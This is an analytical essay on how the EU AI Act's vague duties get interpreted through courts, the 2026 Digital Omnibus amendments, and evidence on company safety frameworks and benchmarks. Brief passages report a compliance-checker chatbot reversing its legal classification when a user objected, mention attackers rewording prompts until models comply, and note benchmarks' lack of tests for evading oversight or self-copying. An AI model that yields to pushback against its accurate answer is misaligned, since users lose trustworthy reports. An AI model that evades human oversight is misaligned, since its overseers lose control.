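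A judgment of the General Court settles the dispute between the company and the Commission. An authoritative interpretation requires an appeal to the Court of Justice, which is limited to points of law. The whole process can take more than seven years. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, the General Court ruled in November 2021, and the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024. At that pace, an AI developer fined in early 2027 would get a final ruling in 2034, when the model in question would be largely obsolete.

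Litigation is more likely to clarify which models the rules cover than how much testing is enough. Judges decide for themselves whether a company has placed a model on the market, because that is a question of law. Deciding whether a test reflects the state of the art requires a complex technical assessment. The EU's courts usually give the Commission some latitude on such assessments, though they check that its evidence is reliable and supports its conclusions.

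### Who could bring a case in a national court?

The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases each began when a person asked a company for an explanation, and national judges then referred questions to the Court of Justice. Questions about high-risk AI systems can reach the Court in the same way, because national authorities enforce most of the rules for these systems and companies will appeal their decisions to national courts.

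This is harder for general-purpose models because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules. The AI Act did amend an EU directive so that consumer organisations can sue over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively. Such an organisation might argue that a developer had not assessed a model's risks properly, as Article 55 requires. The developer would reply that only the Commission can enforce that article. It is unclear who would win, and a national court might have to refer the question of who can enforce Article 55 to the EU Court of Justice before considering whether the risk assessment was adequate.

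The first known reference on the AI Act came from a court in Sofia in late 2024. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, a dispute over phone bills, the court asked among other things about Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that companies make with high-risk systems. Article 86 did not yet apply, and the Court of Justice normally declines to answer questions that cannot affect the case. An answer would not have clarified the duties of model developers anyway, because the reference concerned the use of an automated system.

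Cases about other laws may help determine what the AI Act requires. In 2025 a Hungarian court hearing a news publisher's copyright claim, *Like Company v Google*, asked the Court of Justice whether training a chatbot on the publisher's articles counts as reproducing them under EU copyright law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with that law, so the Court's answer would affect what the policy has to cover.

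### How the Court reads a compromise

The Court of Justice interprets a provision by considering its wording, context and purpose, and sometimes its drafting history. The dispute over unreleased research models shows what each of these can contribute to an interpretation.

The Court starts with the wording in all the official languages, because no version takes priority. The exemption for research and testing in Article 2(8) is one of the clearest provisions in the Act, and it favours OpenAI.

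The context favours the Commission, because Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. Since the Court tries to read a law so that all its provisions have some effect, it would look for a reading that preserves both the exemption and the duty.

Courts often decide such cases by looking at the law's purpose, as they did for the right to an explanation under the GDPR. But a compromise law tends to include the purposes of everyone who negotiated it. Article 1 of the AI Act lists both a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. The Commission would cite protection, and OpenAI would cite innovation. The legislators did not rank these aims, so a court would have to decide which matters more here.

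Drafting history could in principle help decide between the competing readings. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), the Court confirmed that a provision's origins can help to interpret it. OpenAI could point out that the definition's exception for research models was missing from the leaked text of December 2023, and argue that the legislators added it deliberately.

But the argument depends on the record, which does not show who added the exception or why. Whoever added it may have wanted to protect university researchers and never thought about a company's most capable model. Parliament and the governments may also have accepted the wording for different reasons, in which case they had no common intention.

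Private records might not help even if they existed. In *Antonissen* (1991), the Court refused to rely on a declaration in the Council's minutes because the law itself did not reflect it. The rule is sensible because people should not have to obey an understanding they cannot read. But it means negotiators cannot settle an ambiguity among themselves and expect judges to follow. The Court can more safely compare public texts, such as the Commission's proposal and Parliament's position, but the negotiators wrote most of the rules on general-purpose models after these texts.

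The institutions can describe the negotiations to the Court themselves when they submit their views on a case. The Commission would then be supporting its own enforcement by explaining the intention behind a text it helped draft. The judges would have reason to be cautious about this account, and the other side would have few documents to contradict it.

### Questions that nobody has a reason to bring

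Courts answer only the questions that someone brings to them, so some of the Act's unclear provisions may never get an authoritative interpretation if everyone who could sue is content with the one used in practice.

The partial signature of the code of practice is a good test. It is unclear whether the Act allowed xAI to sign only the safety chapter, but the Commission accepts it, and each possible claimant has a problem:

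- xAI benefits from the arrangement and has nothing to complain about.
- A competitor that signed every chapter may resent it, but it would have to find a Commission decision that concerned it directly and individually. It could also withdraw from the chapters it dislikes, which is cheaper than suing.
- A photographer whose pictures xAI used would sue over copyright, and her rights do not depend on whether xAI signed the copyright chapter.
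- A company that builds products on xAI's model can complain to the AI Office, and the Office must hear its views before closing any proceedings that result. But it would more likely complain about missing documentation than about the number of chapters xAI signed.

The question could still come up indirectly. If a consumer organisation sued xAI over poor risk management and xAI relied on the safety chapter, the organisation could reply that signing one chapter does not count as following the code. A national judge might then refer the point to the Court of Justice, but only if the national court accepted the case despite the Commission's exclusive powers and the signature affected the result. The judge could well decide the case without settling the point, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

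The argument is much weaker for the research exemption. If the Commission fined OpenAI under Article 55 for what an unreleased model did, OpenAI could lose up to 3% of its turnover and would have serious legal grounds to challenge the fine. The same is true of a company that the Commission treated as a provider for modifying someone else's model.

A strict reading of the Act by the Commission hurts an identifiable company with lawyers, so it is likely to reach a court if the Commission enforces it. A lenient reading mainly affects people who may never know about it and who have little standing under the Act to object. The AI Office's general complaint tool is for complaints about AI systems, while its channel for complaints about models is open only to companies that build on those models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency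 requirements* (2026). The GDPR, by contrast, gives each person rights of her own, which is how one customer's dispute over a refused phone contract of €10 a month led to a ruling for the whole EU.

Parliament and the national governments could fill part of this gap, because they can challenge a Commission act without showing that it affects them individually. But they too can challenge only acts that have legal effects, and a statement that companies may choose among the chapters of a voluntary code hardly qualifies.

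## Sending the question back to the legislature

Parliament and the Council can rewrite an unclear duty without waiting for a suitable lawsuit, but only the Commission can propose the amendment. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus. One part would amend the AI Act, and another would amend several laws, including the GDPR.

The AI Act part became law in just over eight months, far less time than the courts took to settle the right to an explanation. It mostly changed when duties start, which products they cover and who enforces them, and it added a new ban. It did not change the wording on "acceptable" risk, an "appropriate level" of accuracy or state-of-the-art testing. The GDPR part is still under negotiation.

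### Three trilogues in six weeks

The governments agreed on their mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament agreed on its own on 25 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a paper for the governments' ambassadors. The first trilogue took place on 26 March. By 17 April, staff had settled most of the text in technical meetings and left five topics to the politicians.

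The hardest topic was AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products covered by Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For Section B, most of the requirements take effect only once they are written into the product law. Parliament wanted to move every law from Section A to Section B, and almost all the governments opposed this. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that the second trilogue, on 28 April, collapsed over AI in products after about twelve hours.

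Two days later, the presidency offered the ambassadors a choice of further concessions in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026). Under option C, the Commission would have to limit the AI Act's requirements by 2 August 2027 for products whose own laws protect people equally well. Option D would move only the machinery law to Section B. The negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and the ambassadors confirmed it a week later, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports.

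The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), contains both options but replaces the implementing acts in option C with delegated acts, which Parliament can block. Makers of machinery now know which law to follow, although the Commission still has to add the AI requirements to it. The adopted law postpones that question for the other products, because the Commission must first decide when two laws give an "equivalent" level of protection.

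The negotiators also dropped a clarification that appears in both April papers. Under this new paragraph of Article 9, providers would not have had to identify risks "manifestly not posed" by a system's intended purpose. Without it, a manufacturer of AI-controlled lifts must judge for itself whether it has to consider, for example, risks to freedom of expression.

### Fixed dates for high-risk duties

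The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, subject to latest possible start dates. The adopted law keeps only those latest dates, which are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Companies now know when they must comply, but not what will count as compliance. If the accuracy standard is still unfinished in December 2027, the duty will apply anyway. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have support in place "in due time", but recitals are not legally binding.

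Some products will escape for longer. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 clarifies that one unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell its recruitment tool to a first customer in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.)

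The recital answers the question about units but leaves unclear how much a system can change before it loses protection. It protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", but then says that a "significant change" ends the protection. A company that retrains its tool every month on new applications will want to know which test applies.

The legislature did remove one vague threshold. Article 4 used to require companies to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level. This removes the need to interpret "sufficient", but it also weakens the duty.

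### Who supervises which system?

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. The amendment gives it sole responsibility for many systems that companies build with them.

| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A recruitment tool that OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that an independent company builds on OpenAI's model | National authority |
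| A chatbot that forms part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A credit-scoring system that a bank builds on its own model | National authority |

An employer that uses either recruitment tool remains under national supervision, unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

The Council and the Commission wanted the AI Office's power to be exclusive, but Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the Office did not act. On 17 April the word "exclusively" was still in brackets. The final text keeps the word but allows a national authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach to ask the AI Office to act. The Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

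This makes clear who is in charge. However, the negotiators left in an older sentence, now in Article 75a, that lets an authority send a request if it merely has "reason to suspect" a breach, and that sentence sets no deadline. An authority with little evidence can therefore ask the AI Office to look into a company, but it is unclear whether the Office has to reply.

### The ban on nudification tools

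Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The Next Web traces the ban to the late-2025 controversy over xAI's chatbot Grok, which people had used to undress others in photos.

The four-column document of 17 April shows that the ban was in both Parliament's and the Council's mandates before the trilogues, although accounts differ on this. The Commission's column has no ban. Only the Council's version had a separate ban on child sexual abuse material.

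Both mandates also had an exception for systems with "effective" safety measures. The two sides therefore agreed on that word, but the negotiators still replaced it.

| Text | Safety measures required |
|---|---|
| Parliament's mandate, March 2026 | "effective" |
| Council's mandate, March 2026 | "effective" |
| Compromise of 17 April | "reasonable, proportionate and effective [/adequate]" |
| Compromise of 30 April | "reasonable and adequate" |
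| Adopted law | "reasonable and adequate" |

The Next Web still described the exception as one for "effective" measures when it reported the deal. The Council's papers do not show who asked for the change. The draft of 17 April took account of written comments from the governments, so the change may have come from them. The paper of 30 April does not list the change among the main ones.

Suppose a provider installs the best available filters on its image generator, but 3 of 1,000 prompts designed to get around them still produce a forbidden picture (the numbers are invented). Under the original wording, the provider would have had to argue that filters with known gaps are effective. It can now argue that nobody could reasonably have done better. But the article also requires the measures to "reliably prevent" such pictures, and the filters may not meet that requirement, because anyone with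 a simple script can send 1,000 prompts.

Recital 12 does not resolve this. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. To know what "adequate" means, a provider therefore has to interpret both "state of the art" and "sufficiently reduce". The recital also allows measures that only reduce the likelihood of such material, although the article requires reliable prevention.

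An earlier draft would have helped the provider more. One of its recitals described the ban as imposing "an obligation of means rather than ends", so a provider that took the right measures would not have had to guarantee the result. The adopted Recital 14 omits that phrase. The omission does not prove that the legislators wanted a guarantee, since the same recital still describes the duty as implementing reasonable and adequate measures.

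The ban is clearer for people who use these systems. They break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, whether or not the provider's safeguards are adequate.

Bargaining only partly explains the vague wording in this case, because Parliament and the Council both started with one open term rather than two precise rules. They ended with a looser term after closed talks under pressure from the August deadline. Misreading that term could be expensive, because breaches of the Act's bans carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

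### What counts as personal data?

In the GDPR part, the Commission tried to settle one of the law's oldest questions, which is when data count as personal. It proposed to amend the definition so that information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are no longer personal for an organisation that receives them.

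Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported Article 41a because it would have given this power to a body other than the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). It doubted that a new definition of personal data alone would change how strictly authorities enforce the law. The EDPB opposed both Article 41a and the new definition, as did the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data. Wiewiórowski said the definition would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

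In its drafts, the Council kept the existing definition and replaced Article 41a with a new Article 29a. A Council paper explains that this article would take over part of recitals 26 and 28, including the existing test of whether someone is identifiable. The article would also call for an EDPB opinion on pseudonymisation. A later draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), adds a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people concerned.

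The negotiators moved a phrase about the right to an explanation from an article to a recital. Here the Council wants to move the test from a recital to an article, which would make it binding but no more precise. The Council has chosen the EDPB to interpret the test but postponed deciding what it means, so a developer that wants to know whether its model contains personal data would learn very little from Article 29a.

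### Automated decisions and AI training

The Commission also wanted to specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A phone company could then let software reject customers without showing that its staff couldn't do the job. The change would have clarified when a decision is necessary, but not how much a company must explain. The Council's first compromise appeared to drop it, and White's summary of the final position does not mention it, so the question of necessity will probably stay with the courts.

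On AI training, the Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would have confirmed that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Having a legitimate interest is only the first and easiest of the three steps in the existing test, so developers would still have had to pass the other two. The article would also have given people an unconditional right to object, which the EDPB currently suggests only as an extra safeguard. Agence Europe (2026) reports that the EDPB and the Supervisor supported the proposal on condition that the legislators added safeguards.

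The governments rejected Article 88c in their compromise of 15 April, but developers could still rely on the general rule on legitimate interests, as Meta did. By September, a new draft recognised legitimate interest for AI in a recital. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, therefore overstates both the effect of the decision and its finality.

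Industry and privacy advocates both objected. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objected that a recital would not give companies enough certainty and that national authorities might interpret it differently. After the governments agreed on their final position in October, noyb, a privacy organisation, complained of "massive loopholes for AI". Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also describes the position as opening up personal data for AI training. If the recognition stays in a recital, both complaints could prove right, because authorities could use it to approve more training without developers being able to rely on it.

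The proposal on sensitive data would change more. The Commission wanted an exception for health data and similar information that end up in a training set incidentally, and the September draft kept a version of it. A developer would no longer break the law just because its dataset contained a post about someone's depression. Under the Commission's version, it would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove what it found. If removal took "disproportionate effort", it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs instead. The exception would settle a question that the Cologne judges could only decide provisionally, but someone would then have to decide how much effort is disproportionate for a dataset of trillions of words.

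### Where the GDPR part stands

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October 2026. The presidency had submitted a complete text to the ambassadors in June, after seven working-group meetings and five compromise drafts. White reported on 22 October that trilogues could begin once Parliament had agreed on its own position.

In March, the heads of government called for a deal on all pending Omnibus packages before the end of 2026. The GDPR talks will almost certainly miss that deadline. The AI Act negotiators had a strong reason to hurry, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August. The GDPR negotiators have less reason to, because the current law continues to apply until they agree. The EDPB may therefore finish its guidelines on anonymisation and web scraping before the talks end, and then have to revise them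 if the legislature changes the rules.

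## What unclear duties do to safety work

The Digital Omnibus left most of the AI Act's open terms in place, so developers still have to decide what those terms require when they test a model, protect it and consider releasing it. Open wording could let companies do less safety work or push them to keep up with better methods.

### Two opposed arguments

The case against open duties is about incentives:

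1. If a law does not specify how much testing or protection is enough, the company decides first.
2. Testing costs money and delays a release, so a company with competitors will tend to choose the least demanding reading it can defend.
3. To punish the company, a regulator has to prove that this reading was wrong, which is hard without an agreed measure.
4. Companies will therefore do less than a clear rule would have required.

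The case for open duties is about the speed of change:

1. Nobody yet knows the best way to test an advanced model, and good tests soon go out of date.
2. A fixed list of tests gives companies no reason to run better ones that appear later.
3. A duty to use the state of the art becomes stricter, without any amendment, whenever someone develops a better method.
4. Over several years, an open duty will therefore produce more safety than a fixed rule.

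Negotiators who couldn't agree on a demanding rule might have settled on a clear but lenient one instead of leaving the duty open. Critics of open duties compare them with a rule that is clear and demanding. Supporters of open duties assume that someone will notice a better method and insist on it. The standard can also fall over time if companies judge what is normal by each other's practices.

Critics would have a stronger case if companies loosened their commitments once the duties applied, or if the AI Office dropped cases because it could not show what "adequate" meant. Evidence that companies adopt new tests soon after researchers develop them would help supporters, as would signs that tests popular a few years ago now look inadequate. The finding that governments complied less well with vague directives does not settle the matter, because companies have different incentives. Ideally,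 a study would compare how the same companies treat a clear duty and an open one, but existing studies mostly grade documents, tests and compliance tools.

### Company frameworks before and after the code

Some AI companies had safety frameworks before the code of practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first ones to September 2023, and in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. Judging the code's effect therefore means looking at what companies changed after its final text came out on 10 July 2025.

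*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates the new versions to 20 August and 22 September 2025, so both came out after the code. xAI and Google have both signed its safety chapter, but several of their public commitments became looser.

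| Subject | Earlier version | Version after the code |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment; xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a danger | "Immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | For example, twice the pace of 2020–2024 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
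| Google DeepMind: risk compared with competitors | No provision | A small increase over competitors' risk can help justify a release |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

These changes give some support to the case against leaving duties open, but they come from only two companies, and a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. The AI Office receives the full frameworks, which may be stricter than the public versions. Still, the code requires measurable risk tiers, and Google DeepMind's public threshold for AI research became harder to measure.

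OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It covers the code's four named risks. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, it describes three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second biological tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Those tools are a better baseline than competitors' current models, because the baseline stays the same when another company releases something dangerous.

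The framework is weaker on the other two risks. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, although the code requires independent evaluators unless an exception applies. The public document is only a summary, so it cannot prove a breach of either commitment.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". As a precaution, it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Its framework also defines severe harm in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but does not specify how likely such harm must be before OpenAI has to hold a model back.

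OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how it had aligned its work with the EU's rules, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Many of the practices it lists are older than the code, including the Preparedness Framework of 2023. OpenAI does not go through the code measure by measure or name a test that it added because of the code. It also argues that rules "must remain flexible enough to adapt". This may be right, but OpenAI has an interest in saying it because it benefits from discretion.

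### Independent grades in 2026

If signing the code improved companies' safety work, signatories should have got better grades than Meta, which refused to sign. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The table compares their grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

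| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Safety framework, 2025 → 2026 | Risk assessment, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ → B- | B → C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ → C+ | B → C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ → C | C+ → C+ |
| xAI | Yes | D+ → D | D → D- |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded → F | Not graded → F |
| Meta | No | D+ → C- | D → D+ |

Of the four signatories graded in both years, only Anthropic improved its grade for its framework, and none improved for risk assessment. Meta, which did not sign, improved on both. This is weak evidence about the code, because Meta still has to obey the Act and may have been responding to it or to American state laws. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and one of them was new. Still, nothing in the grades suggests that signing made companies test more thoroughly.

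The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Meta, had published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Google DeepMind, for example, had added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework, but it remained unclear who could stop a release without the executives' consent. Companies may have responded to the deadlines by covering more subjects without committing to more on each one.

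A company can also do more than its public framework requires. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers, even though the wording in its framework is only that it "may" use them.

### Would a fixed list of tests have worked?

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models. Five of the six appeared in leading developers' reports. A language model labelled each question by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code, and the researchers checked its labels against 597 questions that experts had labelled. They then matched the capabilities and tendencies to the code's four risks.

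| Risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Most questions under loss of control tested knowledge of ethical theories, which a dangerous model could also have. The high figure for manipulation is also misleading. The researchers treated false statements as part of that risk, so ordinary factual questions that a model might get wrong counted toward the figure.

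This shows the danger of a fixed list of tests. If the legislature had required the benchmarks that companies used most, a developer could have passed them all without anyone learning whether its model could escape supervision. The finding does not show that developers neglected loss of control, because the six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, reasoning and bias, and companies also run specialised tests for dangerous capabilities.

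A year later, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, chosen for the code's four risks. They rephrased each request in several ways and placed it in an invented workplace scenario. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

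Using the worst-case score instead of the average can change the result of a risk assessment. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50. Article 55 does not specify which score to use. The worst case is the better guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

Even this newer method has limits. A reviewer compared a sample of the altered requests with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. Emmerson and colleagues also accept that experts may disagree about which benchmarks are good evidence for which legal risks.

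Both studies support leaving the choice of tests open, but neither shows that an open duty makes companies choose better tests. Researchers built the 2026 index, and no developer has to use it.

### Compliance checkers for smaller companies

OpenAI can pay lawyers to interpret a word like "appropriate", but a company with ten employees may use a free online compliance checker. Users answer questions about their AI system, and the checker lists the duties that apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 344,000 visits to one checker in May 2026.

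They studied 12 checkers and collected 48 reports by entering the same six invented cases into eight that were based on questionnaires. The cases included software that screens job applicants, a shop's chatbot and an email spam filter. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", and the averages for individual checkers ranged from 34% to 92%. Some hedging is appropriate because a checker doesn't have all the facts, but the reports often didn't specify which missing fact would settle the question.

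The checkers do not always agree about the same system. Tao and colleagues give examples rather than a rate of agreement:

- A checker built on ChatGPT called a system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, and high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. The second answer was correct.
- In one conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected.
- One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while another correctly limited the ban to law enforcement in public places.

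The biometric error arose because the checker's designers left out limits that the Act states for that ban, not because the wording is vague. Vagueness better explains what most checkers omit. Ten of the 12 covered the bans and the classification of high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the main technical duties, such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. Users can easily answer a questionnaire about whether a tool screens job applicants, but their answers cannot establish whether the tool's accuracy is "appropriate" without test results and a standard to compare them with.

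Safety may suffer if a small company learns its risk category and does nothing more. Harmonised standards should help, because a checker could then include questions about specific steps. Until the standards are ready, a report that lists duties without explaining how to carry them out may give the company false confidence.

### Do the duties cover AI agents?

An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The Commission proposed the AI Act before such agents were in wide use, so they are a good test of whether open wording can adapt. For models, it has adapted fairly well. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the code requires providers to test models with the tools and software that turn them into agents. It also tells providers to consider whether AI systems might collude. Nobody had to amend Article 55 for this, which supports the case for open duties.

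The rules for high-risk systems fit agents less well. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but many of an agent's tasks have no correct answer. Suppose a city uses an agent to allocate 100 subsidised flats among 1,000 families, balancing need, waiting time and local policy. Two reasonable officials would choose different families. Measuring how often the agent agrees with past decisions would have the same flaw as in recruitment. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests that robustness, which the same article requires, comes closer to what matters, though it is difficult to achieve in practice.

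Many agents may not have to meet these requirements. In an experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude ran an office vending machine, sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal. An agent that runs a vending machine would probably not count as high-risk, so even a clear definition of accuracy would not have applied to it.

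Whether an agent that can do almost anything is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, to avoid that classification the provider has to exclude high-risk uses explicitly and consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The provider of a general office assistant therefore cannot rely on a one-line exclusion in its terms while advertising how well the agent ranks job applicants.

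Responsibility is also divided. The model's developer can make the model less likely to reveal private data, but it cannot foresee every tool that another company will connect. The company that builds the agent knows the tools but may know little about the model's weaknesses. To help with this, the Digital Omnibus requires a system's first provider to share documentation and technical access with a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. But the first provider can avoid that duty by clearly specifying that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The second company may then have to manage the risk with less information.

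### Wording, enforcement or competition?

Some of these shortcomings would exist even if the law were perfectly clear. One way to tell whether unclear wording contributed to a shortcoming is to ask whether clearer wording would have changed the result with the same enforcement and competition.

| Shortcoming | Would clearer wording alone have helped? | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that published no summary of their training data | Hardly; the Act requires one, on a fixed template | Weak enforcement |
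| Weaker promises to pause development | No | Competition |
| Few senior officers with responsibility for AI risk | Perhaps a little | Little pressure to adopt a known practice |
| Few measures against loss of control | No | Lack of knowledge |
| No verifiable limit on acceptable risk | Yes | Unclear duties |

The missing summaries are the simplest case. A company may be unsure how much detail is sufficient, but that does not explain publishing nothing. Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine it for this. (Companies with older models may still have had time.)

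The promises to pause were voluntary. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds, and that some made their promises depend on what competitors did. Anthropic did explain its reasons in detail when it removed its commitment, as Stelling and colleagues note. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place. A firm promise is harder to keep when a rival is catching up, so competition can make commitments vaguer.

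Companies also neglect practices that need no new research, such as the internal audits and senior risk officers that banks have long had. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median score on risk governance, which includes these practices, was 20%, while a company that combined its peers' best commitments would have scored 75%. The median for measures against loss of control was 6%, but there companies mostly described research they still had to do, and a clearer duty cannot require methods that do not yet exist.

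The best evidence that unclear duties cause harm is that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could check. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would make a model too risky. More staff at the AI Office would not solve this, because officials would still have no limit to apply.

These studies cannot show how well the AI Office will enforce open duties, because the companies wrote almost all the documents studied before the Office could impose fines. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would be the first real test. If the Commission can prove that a risk assessment was inadequate without relying on a numerical limit, the case against open duties will be much weaker.

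The evidence favours leaving test methods open but setting a minimum level of protection. The code already does this for security. A similar minimum for acceptable risk would be harder to write because these risks are hard to measure. The code could at least bar developers from citing the risks of competitors' models to justify a release, so that one company's lower standards don't become an excuse for the others.
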